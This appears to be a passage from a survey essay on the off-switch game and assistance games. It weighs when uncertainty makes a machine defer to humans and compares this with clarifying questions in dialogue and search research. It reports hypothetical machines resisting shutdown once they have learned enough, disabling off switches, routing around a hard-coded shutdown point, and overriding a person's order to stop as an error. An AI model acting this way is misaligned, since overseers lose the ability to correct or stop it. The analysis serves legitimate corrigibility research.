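- **Switching off:** 0
- **Proposing and waiting:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is better by 4, so consulting the user is worthwhile as long as it reduces the payoff by less than 4. This conclusion depends on five premises: the machine is really uncertain, the user knows and chooses well, consulting the user doesn't reduce the payoff, the machine aims at the user's good, and its prior (the belief it starts with) is correct. Critics have challenged all five.

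### Real uncertainty

Uncertainty about how good an action is gives a machine a reason to wait only if the machine is also unsure whether the action is better than doing nothing. If cancelling the subscription were worth either 5 or 15, a rational user would approve in both cases, so waiting would gain nothing. If the machine is certain of the action's value, *U*, waiting is the best choice only when the user never makes a mistake.

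A designer could strengthen the machine's incentive to wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but the machine would then make worse use of what it knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this in a version of the game where the machine gets a noisy clue about what the person wants. The machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss from extra uncertainty is larger when the machine has more actions to choose from, because it is more likely to propose a poor one.

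A more serious objection is that uncertainty shrinks as the machine learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out this argument, which is associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Suppose a machine starts with three theories of what people value. It begins to act on one, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that this theory is wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two is right. As an illustration, a compromise between those two might achieve 50% of the possible value. The programmers are less capable than the machine but know what they want, so they would achieve 70% without it. The machine therefore does better to let them switch it off.

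But the machine may be able to avoid shutdown, gather evidence until it knows which theory is right, and then pursue that one, achieving perhaps 95%. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this limitation. In their game, the machine can learn only from the person's decision, and they acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

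Asking questions doesn't prevent a machine from losing its reason to defer, and may make it lose that reason sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. While it doesn't know the colour, it has some reason to let people take over. Once it asks and learns that the answer is red, it no longer has any reason to defer.

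One attempted remedy is to make the machine believe it can't learn more by observation. Arbital objects that the machine defers only because it thinks people's behaviour reflects what is truly valuable, and if it thinks that, it can learn by watching them.

Russell answered the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that "keep observing" is an action too. Unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the machine can't be sure that people would allow it, so the machine should propose it and wait, as with any other action. He also said that the paperclip machine could arise only from a prior that gave zero probability to what people really want. If the machine's final estimate were only slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably still be far better off than without its help.

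Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which may be long before it is certain. MIRI worries that, under any learning rule anyone can currently state, the machine's average estimate at that point would be far from what people value. Even a machine with a perfect rule wouldn't let people correct it, although it wouldn't need correcting.

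According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people's values that they can't correct. Russell's reply about observation works only while the machine thinks people know something relevant that it doesn't. Uncertainty can therefore support deference while the machine is learning, but it can't guarantee deference afterwards. That matters if the machine has learned the wrong values, which depends on its prior.

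### A person who knows and chooses well

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't assume that real people are rational. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. They model an error-prone person who is less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. If the machine's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

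Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(correction).

The term π′(*U*) measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action when its value rises slightly. In a correction, the person overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting is therefore attractive when the machine is very uncertain and the person responds to the action's real value, but not when the machine has a strong expectation and the person often overrules it for no good reason.

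Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumption of a normal distribution and showed that the machine's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case.

In the subscription example, suppose the user decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether or not the cancellation would be good. Waiting then has an expected value of

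0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

Acting at once is still worth 4, so it is the better choice when *e* is more than one third. Above that value, the benefit lost through wrong refusals exceeds the harm that correct refusals prevent.

If the user refuses a good cancellation with probability *r* and approves a bad one with probability *a*, waiting is worth 8 − 8*r* − 4*a*, so wrong refusals reduce its value twice as much as wrong approvals at the same rate. If the user approves everything, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting at once. It is worth less than 4 if the user refuses every bad cancellation but also more than half of the good ones.

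The more confident a machine is that a person wants something, the smaller the chance of a misleading answer needed to make acting better than asking. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so it is 90% sure she wants it. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. If she always answers correctly, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, where 45 is the booking's average value when she wants it. If her answer has a probability ε of being misleading, this falls to 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant should book without asking when ε is above about 1.2%. A poor connection could cause that many misleading answers, and people also misreport their preferences, sometimes even to themselves.

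This example also shows that deferring differs from learning. If 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, deferring is worth about 39.7, less than the 40 from booking at once. Listening to her answer while remaining free to ignore it is also worth 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said. Listening therefore never leaves the assistant worse off, as the theorem about free information implies, but committing to obey can. This distinction didn't matter in the original game, because a machine that trusted the person completely would follow the answer anyway.

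One reply is that a machine shouldn't obey someone who is mistaken. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) make this case in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, using a model in which a robot learns about a person's preferences from a series of orders. They prove that the best possible robot follows every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot that sometimes disobeys can achieve more for the person, and eventually gains most from disobeying when the person's orders are worst. For example, a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

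*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for such cases in its definition, which asks for machines that don't try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances, since different circumstances may call for different behaviour. But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that an uncertain machine will always defer, and relying on the machine to be right about who is mistaken.

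Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, extended the game to cover this. In their example, a machine has code for deleting some files. The code is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and the user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0. The machine knows only the type of code, and the user knows only the version. Running the code has these payoffs:

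| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. They do better if the machine runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The user can then stop the one disastrous combination, modern code on version 1.0, and the average rises to 1.75.

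Giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a user who sees only the first digit does best with a machine that always waits. If the user can see the full number, the best machine runs one type of code without asking and waits only when it has the other. The user can then infer from the wait which type of code the machine has, and can use that information because they know the full version number.

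Garber and colleagues also found conditions under which the original result still holds. If the machine has no relevant information that the person lacks, or if it can tell the person everything it has observed, there is a best policy in which it always defers. Smaller improvements in communication don't reliably increase deference, and one extra message can reduce it.

In these examples, the machine avoids oversight only because doing so gives the person a higher payoff, so it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything people want. Someone might accept a lower average payoff to keep control.

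### Free consultation

In the off-switch game, an approved action is worth as much as the same action taken without approval. In practice, consulting the user takes time and effort. If asking about the subscription reduces the payoff by 2, waiting is worth 6 instead of 8, which is still better than acting.

If consultation reduces the payoff by only 1, the error rate at which acting without asking becomes better falls from one third to one quarter. For the confident hotel assistant, even a perfectly reliable answer is worth only 0.5, so booking at once is better whenever asking reduces the payoff by more than that.

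One defence of the theorem is that it describes a limiting case, and that designers can make consultation easy with short proposals and a single button. This may help with any one decision, but people who have to approve hundreds of small actions may pay less attention to each, so easier consultation can lead to more errors. Designers can also reserve consultation for actions that could do serious harm, though the machine then needs a reliable way to recognise them.

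Neth adds that a proposal may change what the person wants. A machine that benefits when people's preferences are easy to satisfy might have an incentive to cause such changes. Letting people switch it off would not prevent this, because they might no longer object.

### A machine that aims at the person's good

In an assistance game, the machine's objective is whatever the person actually wants. Yudkowsky objects that nobody knows how to give a modern AI system such an objective. Developers train these systems by rewarding outputs, and that process has no obvious place to specify "maximise what this person wants, which you don't yet know".

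Russell replied that this applies only to systems based purely on deep learning. He said future systems might combine learned components with parts that designers can program directly, and noted that AlphaZero, which mastered board games, already used conventional search. Yudkowsky conceded that developers can train some systems to pursue simple goals in fully defined environments such as games, but he did not think this showed how to make a system pursue goals involving things in the outside world, let alone a person's values.

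The machine must also maximise expected value and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that designers may have good reasons to build machines that don't. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can prefer to avoid free information, because the information might be misleading. A machine that uses ranges of probabilities when the evidence is too weak to support exact ones can also prefer to avoid it. Either machine could refuse to consult people even though it is uncertain about what they want.

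Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so real machines will only approximate it. According to Neth, a machine that gives any probability to updating incorrectly should reject free information in some situations. A designer could avoid the other two problems by not building machines with unusual attitudes to risk. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but considers it a significant drawback, since many people are cautious about risk and may want assistants that share their caution.

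These limits on what anyone can guarantee don't show that a typical machine would often refuse to consult people. Neth answers that a single refusal could be disastrous if the action is irreversible, and that advocates of assistance games haven't shown refusals would be rare. He adapts an example of Russell's in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough and doubts people's answers enough, it will carry out the plan without asking.

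### A correct prior

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer makes a mistake in the part of a machine that represents what people might want. In one example, the machine can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ. The person's preference, θ, is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the machine values the risky route at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

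A faulty machine prefers the risky route whatever θ is, so neither its uncertainty about θ nor an order from the person changes its choice. In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the machine can ever gain in the other cases. Adding an off switch along the risky route doesn't help, because the faulty machine expects to gain by ignoring an instruction to shut down.

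Carey then supposes that the programmer hard-codes the machine to obey that instruction. The person can now order the safe route and, if the machine ignores the order, shut it down. This yields 1 when the machine works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the machine can find a path that avoids the point where the switch works, the faulty version will take it.

Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown creates other problems. If the reward is large, the machine shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly matches what the machine expects to gain by continuing, even a slight gain or loss from avoiding the switch determines whether it accepts shutdown.

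Carey concludes that the theorems are no substitute for a working shutdown button. He recommends a small, separate module that shuts the machine down on command and is simple enough for programmers to verify. The rest of the machine should have no incentive to remove or ignore it. Carey thinks this is feasible within an assistance game, so he objects to relying on uncertainty alone, not to the whole approach.

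Supporters of assistance games can reply that the theorem was never meant to cover a machine with the wrong beliefs, and that designers can reduce the danger by allowing for a very wide range of preferences. Simulations by Milli and colleagues provide some support for this, because it was safer for a robot's model to include too much than too little. A robot whose model left out things the person cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot whose model included irrelevant things was more obedient than necessary, but still did better than one that simply followed orders.

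They also devised a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether its model would have led it to obey if that order had come first. If the model would have led it to obey too few of them, the model is probably wrong, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when the model was missing something and did no harm otherwise.

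Carey shows that the check would miss another kind of error. Suppose the robot's model treats two different actions as the same one. The robot sees the person repeatedly choose what it takes to be a single action and concludes that it predicts the person perfectly. When it starts to act on its own, it always performs the worse of the two actions. If the better one was shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

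Neth's objection about misleading answers makes this premise more demanding. If the person is perfectly reliable, the machine defers regardless of its prior, so designers needn't get the prior exactly right. Once the machine allows for the person making mistakes, a strange prior can lead it to dismiss a sensible refusal as an error. The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from specifying people's values correctly. Neth argues that they would instead have to specify the prior correctly, which may be just as hard.

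### Russell's claim and the theorem

Russell brought this argument to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). Quanta Magazine (2020) lists the book's three principles for beneficial machines: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The principles require this uncertainty only at the start.

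Neth retells the book's example of a hotel booking whose value to the user is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10, while asking first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The calculation is correct if the user always gives the right answer and loses nothing by being asked.

Some of Russell's general statements are less careful. AI and Faith quotes his statement that a machine uncertain about the true objective "will, for example, defer to humans and allow itself to be switched off". This makes deference sound like a consequence of uncertainty alone, while the theorem derives it from uncertainty together with four other premises. Readers have repeated the stronger version. For example, The Roots of Progress says in its short summary of *Human Compatible* that the machine's purpose and uncertainty will cause it to ask people what they want, defer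 to them and let them shut it down.

Russell has also stated the claim more cautiously. His slides in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017) include the premise that a person will switch the robot off only if this leads to better outcomes. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he argues that uncertainty about the objective makes machines "more robust, controllable, and deferential". This comparative claim is easier to defend, because greater uncertainty does strengthen the incentive to wait in the off-switch game when the robot's belief is normally distributed and the person is rational.

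Guaranteeing shutdown requires further conditions. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, gives four that together guarantee that a machine in an assistance game shuts down when it should. Two are that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the machine knows everything the person has observed.

The slogan that uncertain machines should ask instead of acting overstates the theorem. In the subscription example, the assistant expects the user to approve 80% of the time, and it acts as soon as they do. It should also act without approval if consulting the user is too burdensome or the user makes too many mistakes. The theorem is about asking permission for an action the machine has already chosen. It doesn't show that a machine should ask an open question, or which question it should ask.

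The theorem can also favour proposing an action over holding back. Suppose cancelling the subscription had a 20% chance of being worth 10 and an 80% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking would have an expected value of −14, switching off would be worth 0, and proposing the cancellation to a user who always decides correctly would have an expected value of 2. A machine that followed the theorem literally would keep making proposals that the user would probably reject, unless its designers also subtracted a value for the user's time.

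## How the reasons for asking differ

A telephone booking system and a machine in the off-switch game may both pause and ask, "Shall I go ahead?", the first because it may have misheard the city and the second because the person may not want the action at all. Researchers in conversation, dialogue systems, search and AI alignment have given four main reasons for asking, and one question can serve several of them.

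| Reason for asking | What is uncertain | Who pays for the question | What a good answer changes | When not to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To reach shared understanding | Whether the listener has understood the speaker well enough for their purpose | Both people, since asking and answering are joint work | What both take to be understood, which can also shorten later talk | When they already understand each other well enough |
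| To finish a task at least cost | Which of several known goals the user has | The user, through a penalty that the designer estimates | The system's belief about the goal, and so perhaps its next action | When the same action is best whatever the answer, or the answer is worth less than the penalty |
| To find what a searcher needs | What information would help, which the searcher may not know either | The searcher, who has to answer before seeing better results | The query and the ranking, and sometimes the searcher's own idea of the problem | When the system can show results for several meanings, or the searcher couldn't answer |
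| To avoid acting against a person's values | How much the person wants each possible outcome | Both players, because they share one reward, though the basic off-switch game makes asking free | Whether the machine acts at all, and how it handles later tasks | When the answer couldn't change the machine's mind, or the person's effort and mistakes would outweigh the harm avoided |

These reasons lead to different conclusions when no action depends on the answer. If a friend tells a story about someone called Anna, asking "Which Anna?" helps the listener follow it, even if the listener never has to do anything about Anna. A value-of-information calculation assigns that question no value unless the designer has made understanding part of the reward. Designers sometimes add conversational norms to the reward by hand. The ticket system of Williams and colleagues loses 3 points if it asks the caller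 to confirm a city that the caller hasn't mentioned, because people don't talk that way, even though such a question might be the fastest way to find the right ticket.

The reasons for asking also differ in whom a good answer must satisfy. Under the grounding criterion, both parties must believe that the listener has understood. The caller can't see a dialogue manager's belief state, so the system can assign 99% probability to a city while the caller has no idea what it is about to book. Two people may also set different standards for understanding. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching his five-year-old son to work a machine. The father keeps checking long after the son thinks he has understood.

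Search differs from the other three because the person being asked may not know what they need, whereas assistance games usually assume that they do. When the person can't answer, it may be better to offer something than to ask. For example, Fern and colleagues' folder-finding program offers shortcuts to the folder it predicts the user wants. The user can ignore a wrong shortcut, much as a searcher skips an irrelevant result. For part of their theory, Fern and colleagues assume that the assistant's actions never leave the user worse off, which is reasonable for shortcuts but not for deleting files.

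### A dialogue manager as an assistance game

The second and fourth reasons look further apart than their mathematics is. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a result by Shah and colleagues that connects them. If the person in an assistance game follows a fixed policy, finding the machine's best policy is the same as solving a POMDP with one decision-maker. A POMDP dialogue manager can therefore be rewritten as an assistance game with a fixed model of the person:

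| Dialogue manager | Assistance game |
|---|---|
| The trip the caller wants | The reward parameter θ, which only the person knows |
| Probabilities of what callers say, given their goal and the last question | A fixed policy for the person |
| The caller's words, as the recogniser reports them | The person's actions |
| Asking, confirming, booking or giving up | The machine's actions |
| Points for a right or wrong ticket, and for each question | The shared reward |
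| Confirming a trip before booking it | Proposing an action and waiting |

The match needs two adjustments. In CIRL, the machine sees exactly what the person does, while a recogniser makes mistakes. With a fixed model, a designer can handle this by treating the caller and the recogniser together as one unreliable "person". Williams and colleagues also include a hidden record of what the caller thinks the conversation has covered so far. This record changes during the call, whereas θ doesn't, so the designer has to leave it out or allow a second hidden quantity.

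The rewards in their system show how confirmation becomes propose-and-wait. The system earns 10 points for the right ticket and loses 10 for the wrong one, 5 for giving up, and 1 for asking a confirmation question. Giving up is the equivalent of switching off, so we can set its value to zero, which makes a right ticket worth 15 and a wrong one −5. Suppose the manager is 70% sure of the trip, the caller answers truthfully, and the recogniser hears the answer correctly.

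- **Booking at once:** 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 5 = 9
- **Confirming, then booking after "yes" and giving up after "no":** 0.7 × 15 − 1 = 9.5

Confirming is better by 0.5. The off-switch formula gives the same result. The incentive to wait is the smaller of 0.7 × 15 and 0.3 × 5, which is 1.5, and subtracting 1 for the question leaves 0.5.

A real ticket system would try again after a "no". If only two trips were possible, the system could infer from the refusal that the user wanted the other one and book it. That raises the value of confirming from 9.5 to 14. In the off-switch game, the machine gets no second attempt after a refusal.

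### A person who adapts in order to teach

In the ticket system's fixed model of the person, what callers say depends only on their goal and the last thing the system said. This leaves out something important, because callers never change how they speak when they see that the system has misunderstood them. In a full assistance game, the person can teach the machine, as with the paperclips and staples, and the machine can interpret the person's actions with that in mind.

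Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, show what this adds in a simulated kitchen. The person wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot thinks they want salad. The person acts the same way whichever robot they are working with, at one point waiting instead of adding spinach. A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't work out what this means. A robot that expects the person to teach it infers that they want soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach.

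In a larger version with four recipes, the simulated person and robot cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the person taught and the robot expected it, compared with 46% when the robot used standard inference and the person ignored what it was learning. When the person acted almost at random, these rates fell to 29% and 24%, so this kind of teaching depends on fairly deliberate behaviour. Malik and colleagues found that real people also did better at a shared cooking task with a robot that expected teaching. One participant said she tried to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible whichever robot she worked with, which suggests that people may teach a robot whether or not its designers have allowed for it.

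A fixed model can also make the machine impossible to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot building a shape from blocks. From their current position, shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A and puts a block at the side.

A robot that assumes the person acts as if alone expects this move with probability 1 if the goal is A, and ½ if it is B. If *b* is its initial belief in A, its new belief is

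*b* / (*b* + ½(1 − *b*)) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*).

If *b* was 25%, it rises only to 40%, and the robot finishes shape B. Placing a block on top would be worse, since only B needs one there. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, no useful move by the person can stop it from building the wrong shape. A robot that expects the person to teach it avoids this mistake. It takes the block at the side as a sign of A, because a person who wanted B would have made that clear by building upwards.

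This solution can fail when people aren't trying to teach. Someone who wants B might put a block at the side because it is nearer, and the robot would build A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot which expects teaching gives people more control even when its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more to what they do. But greater responsiveness helps only people who know how the robot will interpret them. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that both sides have to use the same convention. Pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one", and either would work if both sides used it. People would have to establish that convention, which is a problem of common ground. In the block game, asking "Which shape?" aloud would also have solved the problem.

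### A machine that could evade correction

None of the ticket system's 16 possible actions stops the caller from objecting or hanging up, so its designers had no reason to consider whether it would have an incentive to do so. The off-switch game is about a machine that can choose whether to let a person switch it off.

The difference is clearer in the game's story than in its payoffs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat disabling the off switch as one way of acting without the person's approval, so it has the same payoff as acting at once. In the formal game, a ticket system that books without confirming makes the same move as a robot that cuts the wire to its switch. To separate the two, a model must either cover later decisions that disabling the switch would affect or include a way around the switch, as some of Carey's examples do.

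### Five test cases

Suppose a voice assistant can't tell whether its user ordered 15 or 50 chairs. The first two reasons both favour asking, unless something else settles the number, such as a room that holds only 20. Research on grounding is the most useful guide to wording the question. "Fifteen?" might be misheard too, so "One five?" would be better. A shopping site could show both quantities with their prices and let the user choose. Assistance games add little here, because the user's preferences aren't in doubt, and the standard version doesn't include mishearing. A machine that proposed "50 chairs" and waited would avoid a bad order, but if the user just said "no", it would have to work out why.

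The instruction "clean up my desktop" is dangerous if an agent takes it to mean deleting files when the user wanted them sorted into folders. The agent thinks it has understood, so it has no difficulty to report. It could still show how it understood the instruction by saying "I'll delete these 40 files", which would let the user object in time. Weighing the harm of a mistake against the inconvenience of a question also favours checking, provided the agent gives some probability to sorting. If it considers only deletion, it will calculate that asking has no value.

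Shared understanding only requires settling what the user meant, but an assistance-game agent also has reason to check whether the result would be acceptable given the user's values. It may be certain that a user who said "clean up" the desktop meant "delete", and still not know whether the user would want to lose a particular file. The agent could reduce the need to ask about either the meaning or the result by moving everything into a new folder, which clears the desktop and is easy to undo.

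The accounts disagree most about a clear order that the person would regret. Suppose an employee tells an agent at midnight to send a resignation letter to the whole company. The agent knows what the words mean, which letter to send and who should receive it. Asking "Are you sure?" would not be a clarification request, because nothing is unclear. A task-based system whose goal is to send the letter has no reason to wait either. A reference librarian might ask why the person wanted something, but only to help find it, not to question whether they should have it.

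In an assistance game, the order is evidence of what the employee wants, and the agent can weigh it against other evidence. Milli and colleagues trace the idea of following a user's intent over their literal order to the "Do What I Mean" systems of 1970. They also found that a robot can serve an error-prone person better by sometimes disobeying, which gives the agent a possible reason not to send the letter, or at least to check first.

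But that reason depends on how the machine models regret. CIRL assumes that preferences stay the same, so it has no direct way to represent someone who wants to resign at midnight but doesn't in the morning. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change between rounds, but they fix the whole sequence before the game starts, so nothing the machine does can alter what the person later wants. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a robot that ignored that a person was still learning their own preferences could do worse than no robot at all. An agent that queried every clear order in case the person later regretted it would be tiresome to use.

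A rule based on a system's own uncertainty won't help when the system is confident and wrong. A dialogue manager that is sure of the wrong city will book it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warn that a machine overconfident about the value of its actions will be hard to correct. The block-building robot shows that a system can fail in this way without being close to certain.

Ordinary conversation handles this case better because people often show what they have understood even when they have no doubt about it. In the British directory enquiries calls that Clark and Brennan discuss, customers repeated the telephone number back over 70% of the time. An operator who hears a wrong digit can correct it, even if the customer didn't suspect a mistake. A page of varied search results also lets the searcher notice that the system has misunderstood. Designers can copy this habit by making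 an agent state what it is about to do before any serious action, however confident it is. This check still fails if the person approves without reading, or if both sides use the same word for different things, as in the survey interview about work for pay.

The last case is a person who answers badly, perhaps because they are distracted or don't understand the question. In conversation, a listener checks answers too, and can ask again after an odd one. A dialogue manager can give unreliable answers less weight, and stop asking if they help too little. A search engine can show results instead.

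An assistance-game machine makes a similar calculation, but if it dismisses an order to stop as a human error, it may remove the last check on its own mistakes. When a ticket system dismisses "no" as a recognition error, the caller only gets the wrong ticket. Neth's objection about misleading answers is strongest when the answer is an order to stop.

As a partial remedy, Milli and colleagues offer a robot that acts on whichever preferences make the person's past orders most likely, instead of averaging over all the possibilities. In their model, this robot behaves the same even if it misjudges how error-prone the person is, and it is at least as likely as any comparable robot to follow the first order. The robot that would do best with a perfect model lacks this protection. Designers who aren't sure how well people will answer may therefore prefer a method that would do slightly worse with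 a perfect model.

### An older calculation or a new argument?

One view is that the assistance-game claim is the older value-of-information calculation applied to a wider unknown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem about free information, and both methods give the same number in the booking example. The unknown isn't necessarily new in kind either. Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward parameters can represent anything that encodes the shared goal, such as the tests that software has to pass. Many dialogue researchers would call that the user's intention. And before CIRL, Doshi and Roy had already modelled how much clarification a wheelchair user would tolerate as an unknown.

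The case that the assistance-game argument is new begins with how earlier systems handled uncertainty about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in a standard Markov decision process, a machine can replace an uncertain reward with its average without changing its behavior, but only if it can't learn more about the reward. Doshi and Roy's system also planned with averages. In the example of the unused subscription, cancelling was worth 4 on average, so a machine that kept only this average would cancel without consulting anyone. It would have a reason to wait only if it treated the user's decision as evidence about the reward.

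The conclusions also concern different questions. Dialogue researchers calculated when a question would produce a better booking, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked why a machine able to prevent people from stopping it would choose not to. An old theorem can support a new argument if it is applied to a new question. The assistance game differs further by treating the person as a second player, because a model that treats the person's behavior as fixed can't be used to work out how that person should teach.

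In the single-decision game, renaming "book without confirming" as "disable the off switch" doesn't change the calculation, as a defender of the first view could point out. The game uses the older calculation for a new purpose, to explain why a machine might accept correction. The mathematical difference is clearer in longer games, where the person and the machine adapt to each other and a solution has to cover both.

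If the assistance-game argument is about oversight, though, it has to meet a harder test than a booking system does. Arbital's objection about a machine that has finished learning applies to any value-of-information calculation, because an answer has no value if it can't change the machine's decision. A booking system that stops asking once it is sure will occasionally sell a wrong ticket, and its designers can accept that. But a shutdown button, as Carey points out, is meant to work when every other assurance has failed, and by then the machine may be sure that it is right.

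## Where the habit of asking in current assistants came from

Computer programs were already asking their users clarifying questions in the 1970s, before the assistance-game argument existed. The argument could still be the reason today's assistants ask. The habit may also have come from neither dialogue research nor the assistance-game argument, since anyone who builds a product that guesses wrong may think of having it ask instead.

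| Year | Conversation, dialogue systems and search | Assistance and alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Taylor describes how librarians question their clients | – |
| 1971 | Winograd's SHRDLU tells a user that it can't tell which pyramid they mean | – |
| 1989 | Clark and Schaefer explain how a question extends the acceptance of an utterance | – |
| 2000 | Paek and Horvitz, and Roy and colleagues, weigh questions against mistakes | Ng and Russell publish algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning |
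| 2007 | Williams and Young set out an influential POMDP dialogue manager | Fern and colleagues model an assistant that infers a hidden goal |
| 2015 | – | Soares and others study how to make a machine accept shutdown |
| 2016 | – | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game |
| 2019–2020 | Qulac, MIMICS and ClariQ provide data on clarifying questions in search | Russell's *Human Compatible*; Shah and colleagues' comparison of assistance with reward learning |

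Research on conversation and dialogue systems clearly predates the assistance-game argument. The order is less simple for research on search. Taylor and Belkin wrote decades before the first paper on assistance games appeared in 2016, but the main data sets came three or four years after that paper, so they can't have been a source for it. That doesn't mean they derive from it, since search researchers had their own reasons to study clarifying questions and their own materials. Qulac, for example, reused queries from earlier research on diversified search results.

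### Citations between the two literatures

The 2016 paper that introduced assistance games cites 26 works, none of them a study of clarification requests, conversational grounding or dialogue management. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start instead from Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people who can't interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure they gave it the right purpose. They mention King Midas and a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so it keeps dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. They then compare their model with inverse reinforcement learning, optimal teaching and the economics of employers and employees.

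Two of the works they cite come close to the older literature. One is the 2014 article by Fern and colleagues, whose hidden-goal model they describe as a special case of their own. The other is a 2010 paper by Golland, Liang and Klein on generating descriptions of where things are. It covers how a speaker can prevent misunderstanding by choosing words that a listener will interpret correctly, not how a listener asks for clarification.

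The work on teaching has a closer parallel in robotics than in conversation research. In a 2012 study by Cakmak and Lopes, a knowledgeable teacher chooses examples that reduce a learner's uncertainty as much as possible. Tellex's group used a similar measure in the same year to choose which questions an uncertain robot should ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues may have known about dialogue research without citing it, since a short conference paper can't cite everything its authors know. But the missing references do show that they didn't present the paper as an extension of that research. The mathematics is similar, but neither group needed to borrow it from the other, because POMDPs and the value of information were available to both. The two literatures may therefore have drawn on decision theory independently.

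Work written before 2016 could not have drawn on assistance games in their published form. Later papers have to be checked individually for that influence, and at least one experiment explicitly draws on both literatures.

### An experiment that draws on both

In 2022, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained GPT-3 to ask for clarification when a question was vague. They describe their method as inspired by assistance games and compare it with research on conversational search, including Qulac and MIMICS. Earlier researchers had used purpose-built models to detect vague questions, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a single language model to decide whether to ask, write the clarifying question and give the final answer.

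For the training data, human annotators wrote a clarifying question for each of 611 vague questions. For "How old is Harry Potter?", the annotator asks whether the user means the character, the actor, the book or the film. The annotators then answered their own questions as the user would, once for each possible meaning. This produced 1,771 short conversations. Krasheninnikov and colleagues added 12,311 clear questions with direct answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate the whole collection. In the tests, another copy of GPT-3 played the user.

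The table shows the share of final answers that exactly matched a correct one.

| Version of GPT-3 | Vague questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to answer | 14.0% | 24.4% |
| Trained to ask, and free to choose | 16.1% | 24.2% |
| Trained to ask, but made to answer directly | 13.4% | 24.4% |
| Trained to ask, and made to ask every time | 16.6% | 20.5% |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison because they use the same model. Asking raised its score on vague questions by 3.2 percentage points and lowered its score on clear ones by 3.9. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the simulated user, which had never been trained to answer clarifying questions about clear requests.

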